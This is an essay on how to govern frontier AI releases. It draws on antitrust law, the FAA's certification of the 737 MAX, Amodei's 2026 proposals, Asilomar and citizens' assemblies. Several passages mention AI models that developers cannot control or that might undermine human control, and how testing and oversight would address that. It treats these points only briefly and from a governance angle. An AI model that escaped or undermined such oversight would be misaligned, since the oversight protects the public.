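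Congress is considering a narrower exemption. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July, and the bill has House sponsors from both parties. According to its official title, it concerns how antitrust law applies to "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks". Banks's office (2026) calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor".

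According to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), the act would let companies share information and help one another against covered security risks, such as foreign adversaries stealing, copying or weaponising American models. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and bear the burden of proving that they qualified for protection. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal, as would coordination on anything other than the covered risks.

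These terms would make the safest remedies slightly safer, but they would not protect a veto, which is close to a boycott, and would probably do little for developers who wanted to pause because they couldn't control their own models. A version that Representative Bob Latta offered in the House, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also exempt companies that exchange information or assistance only to coordinate ways of reducing the covered risks "via delaying". That could protect at least some pauses, depending on which risks the final text covered.

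Neither version has become law. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The Schiff–Banks bill went to the Judiciary Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

### European law

Even a generous American exemption wouldn't protect developers in the European Union, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, on details of their diesel exhaust systems so that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required.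 The Commission didn't accuse them of fixing prices, and a pause would limit technical development much more directly. Companies can defend an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if it gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. The last condition would be hard to meet if every leading developer joined. European judges have sometimes been more willing than American ones to accept a public-interest reason for restricting competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants to protect lawyers' independence. But in 2023 the court ruled that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a joint pause might count as one.

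## Moving the decision to a public licensing authority: aircraft certification

Developers who vote on releases or pause together risk breaking antitrust law, but they don't break it by obeying a public authority. Under licensing, the law forbids a step until such an authority permits it. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, by deciding which ones may fly in the United States. Airliners have become extremely safe under this system. However, the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of these planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

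### How an aircraft design gets approved

A manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design. They then agree on the rules the design must meet. For a new airliner, these are mostly the rules in force on the application date, plus special conditions for features that no existing rule covers. Next they agree on certification plans, which set out how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.

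The manufacturer does this work, and the FAA, or someone acting for it, decides whether the results satisfy each rule. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft, and a separate group of officials decides what training airline pilots will need. The FAA issues the type certificate only after these steps are complete. The manufacturer needs another approval for its factory, and every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

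The rules are stricter for failures with worse results. A failure that engineers rate "major" may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. One rated "catastrophic" may happen no more than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it.

The FAA can't check everything itself. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Since 2009 it has authorised a unit inside Boeing to make many certification decisions on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes the unit had about 1,500 members, all on Boeing's payroll, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

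### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a change to the 737, a design the FAA had first approved in 1967. A changed design has to meet current rules mainly in the parts that change. The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020).

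The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only in sharp, fast turns, when it detected both a steep angle and a high g-force, and it moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could set it off.

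FAA test pilots knew about this change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who set the level of pilot training did not. That same month Boeing asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

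Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would correct it within a few seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency.

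A panel from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign authorities concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Delegating checks to the manufacturer can work if the regulator keeps the riskiest ones. But the FAA relied on information from Boeing to decide which checks to keep, and the information about MCAS was out of date.

### The crashes, the grounding and the reforms

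On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that misread the angle of attack by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 final report, including the reliance on one sensor, missing information in the manuals, and mistakes in maintenance and in how the crew worked together.

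The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond. In December its staff estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after. On 12 March Elwell still said he saw no basis for a grounding, but the FAA ordered one the next day.

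The US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, so that it compares two sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilot. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

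In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS, required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who put undue pressure on those employees. These reforms deal with design, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts at the factory. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed.

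### One decision instead of five

In the running example, any of five developers can take a harmful step alone, and at least one does so 58% of the time. If a public authority must also approve the step, and it judges as well as one developer but errs independently, the step goes ahead only 9% of the time. That happens when at least one developer wants to take the step (58%) and the authority wrongly approves it (16%). The most optimistic developer can still apply, but its estimate alone no longer determines whether the step is taken.

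| Who decides | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step held |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five developers | 58% | 0.01% |
| The authority must approve | 9% | 16% |
| Two independent review teams, using their average | 4.5% | 8% |
| The authority leans half a unit towards caution | 4% | 31% |
| The authority leans half a unit towards approval | 18% | 7% |
| The authority accepts each applicant's own finding | 58% | 0.01% |

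The last row, where the authority adopts whatever the applicant concludes, is the extreme case of what happened with MCAS. There are five deciders again, and the government only formally approves their decisions. If the dependence is partial, and half of the variance in everyone's errors is shared because the authority and the developers read the same test results, the 9% rises to about 13%.

A second review team reduces both kinds of error only if it does its own work. Europe's regulator also certified the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA. After the crashes, it insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI authority could reduce its errors with an independent second review, or by asking rival developers for their estimates. But those developers might skew their estimates to hold a competitor back.

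The authority's bias is harder to measure. People usually expect regulators to be too cautious, because patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified, while nobody can identify those who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. Before the crashes, the FAA seems to have not been cautious enough, since Boeing was complaining about delays and the hidden flaw had not yet killed anyone. Congress also pushed in this direction, with a law signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash that pressed the FAA to delegate more.

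An AI authority will probably behave like the FAA before the crashes. Developers will tell it every week what delay costs them, while the catastrophe it exists to prevent may never have happened before. After a first disaster, it may become too cautious. Publishing the reasons for each decision and how long it took would expose both biases, and so would giving applicants and outside scientists a right of appeal.

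Deadlines are a common remedy for slow reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that medicines the US drug regulator had approved just before its deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The regulator's staff disputed some of the study's data. An authority with a deadline should at least be allowed to say that it needs more time.

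### From aeroplanes to control rods: Amodei's proposals

The June essay proposes mandatory outside testing of every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of the four areas. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's accompanying framework also includes fines that are tied to a developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

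Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, covers more of the steps that a review at release would miss. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) set out its five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
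2. Government agencies, or testers they license, must test frontier models. The government may block training and internal use as well as sales, under a defined procedure.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators with roughly employee-like access.
4. A much more capable model can't help to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.
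5. An agency sets thresholds of capability, each with safety requirements, and blocks models that pass a threshold without meeting them.

The fourth principle, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a reactor, applies to runs in which AI improves AI, the step whose reversibility is hardest to judge. It gives people time to examine a model before its successor inherits its faults. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

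For the fifth principle, Amodei also considered capping the computing power companies may use for research. He prefers blocking models because it gives developers a direct reason to make them safer, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). The agency could act even when a model posed no immediate danger. This power goes much further than Anthropic's draft bill, which would let a judge halt only models that posed a near-term risk of large-scale harm.

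An aircraft stays on the ground until the FAA approves it, and none of these texts clearly adopts that rule for AI. A power to block lets a model go ahead unless the authority objects. The difference matters when the authority can't reach a decision. Suppose this happens with 30% of the steps it reviews. If undecided steps go ahead by default, a harmful step goes ahead 24% of the time and the authority holds back 11% of beneficial steps. If undecided steps are held by default, the figures are 6% and 41%. The default could be to hold steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights, and to allow hosted releases.

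### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The House committee found signs of it in aviation, including cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Hot Air, a conservative site, argues against Amodei that the only outsiders able to evaluate frontier models belong to a movement close to Anthropic, so a law requiring evaluators would give the company influence over its rivals. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that AI companies want barriers they can define themselves.

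There are few expert evaluators, and Anthropic has ties to many of them. That is a better reason for the government to train and pay its own evaluators than for it to have none, because without them the only experts left would be the companies' own staff.

Who chooses and pays the testers may matter more than where they come from. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. If AI developers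 pick their own testers, the most lenient will tend to win the business. A licensing law could instead assign private testers as the experiment did.

Companies can also easily meet paperwork requirements without changing what they do. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. He supports risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a rule for them that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's third principle would partly address this, because they could compare a report with what staff say and do. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate problems. A similar team inside Boeing, able to report directly to the FAA's training officials, might have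 heard about the change to MCAS.

### Small firms, speed and political favour

Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. Amodei says the regulation he supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Hot Air replies that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. If Hot Air has the draft right, the objection is fair, but Congress could fix it by changing the number. It could also add a revenue test, as California does for its heavier duties, and let the agency raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. A cheap but dangerous model would then be exempt, so the agency would still need some way to bring such a model under review.

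Speed is a more serious difficulty. Boeing's application took five years even for a modified aircraft, while AI developers replace their leading models every few months. Aviation engineers can also calculate failure rates from decades of records, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of OpenAI's proposed framework, whose measurements, thresholds and assessors mostly don't exist yet. Desai says of Amodei's thresholds, "Until they exist, blocking models above the threshold can't be enforced."

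Amodei writes in a footnote to his June essay that when Anthropic fixed a rigid list of requirements in advance, items that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. A statute could therefore name the risks and leave an agency to write and revise the tests. But the agency would have great discretion in the early years, when its tests are least reliable.

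Officials with discretion over licences may use it for political favouritism. The June essay calls for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the November one for avoiding "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The danger is already real. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable after learning of a vulnerability. LawAI, a legal research group, called this a de facto licensing regime and argued that it showed the need for a federal statute. Published criteria, written reasons and a judge who can review them would make favouritism easier to challenge, though they wouldn't stop a president from appointing a friendly administrator. But the Fable decision shows that an administration can already block a model without any of these protections.

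Others object that the authority would reach too few models. Hot Air points out that a US law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, scored within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. The FAA reviews foreign airliners before American airlines can fly them, and an AI authority could do the same for foreign models that companies sell as a service. It couldn't do much about weights that people have already downloaded. In reply, Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers with export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

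Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would avoid case-by-case safety judgments, but someone would still have to use the same unreliable tests to decide which models it covers.

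### Forbidding beforehand and punishing afterwards

Most of the AI laws passed so far act after a developer has made its decision.

| Jurisdiction | General power to forbid a release beforehand | Main powers and duties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Evaluations, fines, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California | No | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and fines |
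| New York, from January 2027 | No | Similar duties to California's |
| Illinois | No | Annual independent compliance audits from 2028 |
| US federal government | No | Voluntary testing; export controls in at least one case |

The EU's powers are the strongest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. A developer must notify the Commission about its most powerful models but doesn't have to wait for approval.

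American states have come close to banning the release of dangerous AI models, then backed away. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version they agreed with the governor dropped that ban and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum fine is $1 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly found that, across the states up to June 2026, the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law.

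States are also trying to create a supply of auditors. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would set up a state register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct. Illinois's audits would give registered auditors work, but neither measure lets an auditor stop a release.

Fines work well for harms that a company can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion is considering a release that would earn it $20 billion and has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release isn't worthwhile for the world. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to lose at most $10 billion and goes ahead. Shavell made this argument for regulation over liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Amodei wants both regulation and liability. He would keep developers liable for careless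 harm even when they had complied with the new rules, and would let states set stricter rules than Congress.

A recall works only if the product can still be withdrawn. The FAA could ground every MAX in the country within hours because it knew where they were and airlines obeyed. The Commission could stop a hosted model almost as quickly, but it couldn't recall published weights. A legal power that begins at release is therefore too late to prevent the publication of weights or a run in which AI improves AI.

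## Who may decide for everyone: Asilomar and the AI companies' own bodies

An agency can block a model that others would have used, and a developer can publish the weights of a model that might harm others. People who had no part in these decisions can reasonably ask what gives the agency or developer the right to decide for everyone. Molecular biologists faced this question in 1974 and 1975, when they paused some of their own experiments and then set the terms for resuming them.

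### The pause and the meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg put off that part of the work. New enzymes soon made splicing much easier, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Any laboratory could have ignored the request. Berg (2004) later listed irreversible changes to the environment among the fears of the time.

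In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the paused recombinant DNA experiments. Around 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg drew up the final list himself, and nearly everyone on it was a leading molecular biologist, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991). A few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

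The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told participants that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technique for biological warfare, but that they hadn't come to discuss it. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left that out (Cobb 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). By then the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

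Participants also received an open letter in which Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, objected to any decision made "without public participation". The participants never formally discussed the letter. Nobody from the group attended, and one member said later that a single left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a show of hands just before the noon deadline on the last day. Four or five people voted against it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he couldn't support a text whose wording he hadn't seen.

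In the published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of containment. Precautions would be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more. Some experiments still had to wait, including work with highly dangerous organisms and with toxin genes. The day after the meeting, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976, but they didn't bind private companies.

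The NIH committee at first consisted of scientists. In December 1978 it gained 14 new members, six of them non-biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The committee discussed proposals and public comments in open session, and the NIH director made the final decision. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists had protested against adding lay members, fearing that they wouldn't understand the science.

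### Cambridge appoints its own board

In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory at the second-highest containment level in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about it in a local weekly and called public hearings. The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months and also asked for a review board.

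The city manager filled the board with residents, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a doctor and a former mayor, according to his letter to the council (City of Cambridge 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and few who knew the subject had an open mind.

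In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory staff. The council made this law and banned work at the highest containment level. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes the board's view that its broad membership had kept it from worrying about whether the universities would lose money or researchers. Baltimore, whose laboratory was in Cambridge, complained that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed.

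Scientists had feared that the public would shut down their research, but a board of residents gave them most of what they wanted. The rules even attracted business. The biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the argument there was over, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, abandoned a site in Somerville, which had no rules, after residents objected. By 2024 about 90 communities in the Boston area had rules of their own.

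### Did Asilomar work?

The case that it did is fairly strong. Scientists who competed fiercely held back for months, though no law or penalty forced them to. The hazards they feared haven't appeared. *Pathogen Security* credits them with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early, and praises guidelines that the NIH could update as knowledge improved.

Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975, thinks neither the absence of disasters nor the benefits of the research should count in Asilomar's favour, because nobody at the meeting could have foreseen either. That seems right, since outcomes depend on luck as well as on how carefully a decision was made.

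Critics reply that the meeting was partly meant to avoid legislation. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The meeting also narrowed the debate. In the early 1970s people had argued about whether anyone should alter human genes at all, but after Asilomar, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, they argued mostly about escaped microbes, regulation and who should have a say. The Cambridge board similarly set aside what it called "philosophical issues".

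The scientists were the best people to estimate how likely a microbe was to escape, but they had no special knowledge of how much risk a family living near the laboratory should accept.

AI developers would find it harder to wait voluntarily than the biologists at Asilomar did. South Seattle Emerald (2025) doubts that even biologists could hold another Asilomar, now that so many of them have a financial stake in the results. A laboratory that waited in 1975 lost time and perhaps a discovery, while a frontier developer that waits also loses customers.

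### Four tests of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate when people have good reason to accept it even if they would have chosen differently. Four tests cover most of what they could reasonably ask of it.

- **Authorisation:** someone entitled to grant the power to decide has granted it.
- **Representation:** the people who will bear the effects have a voice, or a representative who answers to them.
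- **Public reasons:** the decider publishes its evidence and reasoning, so that outsiders can judge them.
- **Contestability:** people who object can take the decision to someone with the power to change it. For an irreversible step, they need that chance before the step happens.

Who is represented can change the decision. In the earlier example, five labs' estimates of the risk of disaster averaged 7.6%. They held back because a release that would gain 7 or lose 100 was worthwhile only if the risk was below about 6.5%. Now suppose half of the loss would fall on people with no seat in the group, and the members ignore that half. They compare a gain of 7 with a loss of 50, so the release looks worthwhile at any risk below 7/57, or about 12%, and they go ahead on the same estimate. Better testing can't correct this, because nobody has made a mistake about the model.

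The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy that comes from good results ("output") from legitimacy that comes from fair procedure ("input"). For example, people tolerate a good deal of secrecy in a central bank that keeps prices stable, because of its results. But a record of good results does little to justify a step that nobody has taken before, and if the step goes badly, the group can't undo it. The legitimacy of an irreversible step therefore has to depend more on fair procedure. Fair procedure isn't enough on its own, because people can still vote fairly for a step that turns out to be disastrous.

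| Who decides | Authorisation | Representation | Public reasons | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | The scientists themselves; the NIH adopted the result | Almost entirely scientists | A published statement | Later revision by the NIH |
| Cambridge | An elected council | Local residents | A published report | Another council vote, or an election |
| A developer alone | Its own management | None for outsiders | Whatever it chooses to publish | Mostly lawsuits afterwards |
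| The planned standards authority | Its members | Outside experts, if it follows Hassabis's design | Not yet announced | Not yet announced |
| The US and UK testing institutes | Elected governments | Through those governments | The UK institute publishes; the US one has stopped | Little to contest, since neither can block a release |
| A licensing agency | A statute | Through national elections | Written decisions, if the law requires them | A court, if the law allows it |

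A developer acting alone does worst on the tests, and this is the usual alternative to a joint body today. One company's management decides for everyone, and the most optimistic company goes first. A joint body that fails two of the tests may still be an improvement on that, although critics often compare joint bodies with an ideal democratic process instead.

When developers decide separately, a customer or a worried employee can go to a rival that sees things differently. They lose that option if all developers follow one private body. It therefore seems fair to expect more of such a body than of a single company, particularly once it starts to bind firms that never joined.

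A licensing agency passes most of the tests in principle, but it answers to voters in only one country. People elsewhere would face the same risks from published weights but have no say. Governments also have their own interests. Canada signed November's Paris declaration on AI safety, and its government has announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI company Cohere, as Global News reported. A Canadian regulator judging one of Cohere's models would have a conflict of interest because of that investment.

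### The objections of 2026

The most common objection to the companies' plans is that rivals would be governing themselves, and the subscribers suing over the slowdown make this complaint. In a reply quoted by Tom's Hardware, Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for them.

Trump had a different answer, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". If an elected government has considered a slowdown and declined, a private agreement to slow down could look like an attempt to bypass voters. Developers are still free to restrain themselves, since no law requires a company to release a model and Trump himself signed an accord that relies on self-policing. But the government's refusal gives them no authority to restrain anyone else, as they would by vetoing a rival's release.

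Hanley and Rao called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they still offer a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Treating private arrangements as temporary is probably the best answer to this objection, provided that something ends them.

The other main complaint is about who can join. China Daily, a state newspaper, described the proposed agreement as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It added that a global framework without China wouldn't be quite global. Part of the reply is that membership can widen. Cohere, whose chief executive had called the leading American labs a cartel, signed the Paris declaration alongside two of them, though China didn't sign.

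Asilomar shows that inviting a country's scientists guarantees little about what its government will do. Soviet scientists attended, and at the end one of them said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. His government was running a secret weapons programme at the time. Inviting Chinese developers would make an AI body more representative and might help it write rules they would accept, but someone would still have to check whether they followed those rules.

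### Whom the public trusts

Surveys don't show an obvious choice for who should decide. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

People in other countries are also wary of letting the United States decide. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face attack and the companies' calls to slow down, so opinion may have shifted.

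### Seats, reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Public members can make a private body more representative if they have votes, their own staff and access to test results. A single outsider on a board of developers would be in much the same position that Science for the People expected to be in at Asilomar. Someone other than the developers should choose the public members, because the companies will tend to pick people they find agreeable.

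The body could publish its reasons with each decision, including dissents, as the H5N1 board did. If the evidence would help an attacker, it could publish a summary, give the full version to a few cleared outsiders, and let them say publicly whether the summary is fair. For irreversible steps, it could wait 30 days between approval and action so that someone can appeal. People who took no part in the decision should hear the appeal.

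To keep the body temporary, its powers could expire after two years unless a legislature renewed them. Someone would need the job of reviewing its rules before that date, because rules can disappear unnoticed. In 1978 Cambridge accidentally repealed its own DNA rules while passing another ordinance, and noticed only when Biogen enquired about moving in. By then the oversight committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce anything.

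Biogen also objected to full yearly permit reviews, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a site that the city could then close. The city settled for an annual inspection. An AI body could similarly let its powers expire without reopening every release it had approved.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen members of the public, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. The Cambridge board worked in a similar way, except that an official chose its members.

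Small versions have already considered AI. In November 2023, during the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit, the non-profit Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI with 11 members of the public. They called for a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. No government had to respond. Eleven people is also too few to represent a country. A group that makes up 5% of the population has a 57% chance of being absent from a random panel that size (0.95^11), compared with 0.6% for a panel of 100.

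Companies have tried larger exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model's behaviour. About half of their rules overlapped with those Anthropic had already written, and Anthropic trained a test model on the public's version. The exercise did make use of public opinion, but Anthropic chose what to ask and could have ignored the results.

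Ireland's assembly on abortion had a route to a binding decision. Its 99 members recommended changing the constitutional ban, a parliamentary committee took up their report, and in 2018 voters repealed the ban with 66% in favour. An AI assembly would need a similar route, such as a promise from the legislature to vote on its recommendations by a fixed date.

An assembly would be too slow to judge each new model, and its members would depend heavily on whoever explained the test results to them. It is better suited to questions that experts can't settle, such as how much worse it is to approve a harmful release than to needlessly delay a safe one. The five developers would need that ratio to choose a voting rule, and safety tests can't supply it. An assembly could propose a ratio before anyone applies for a release, and the testers would then measure each model against a limit that neither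 they nor the developers had chosen.
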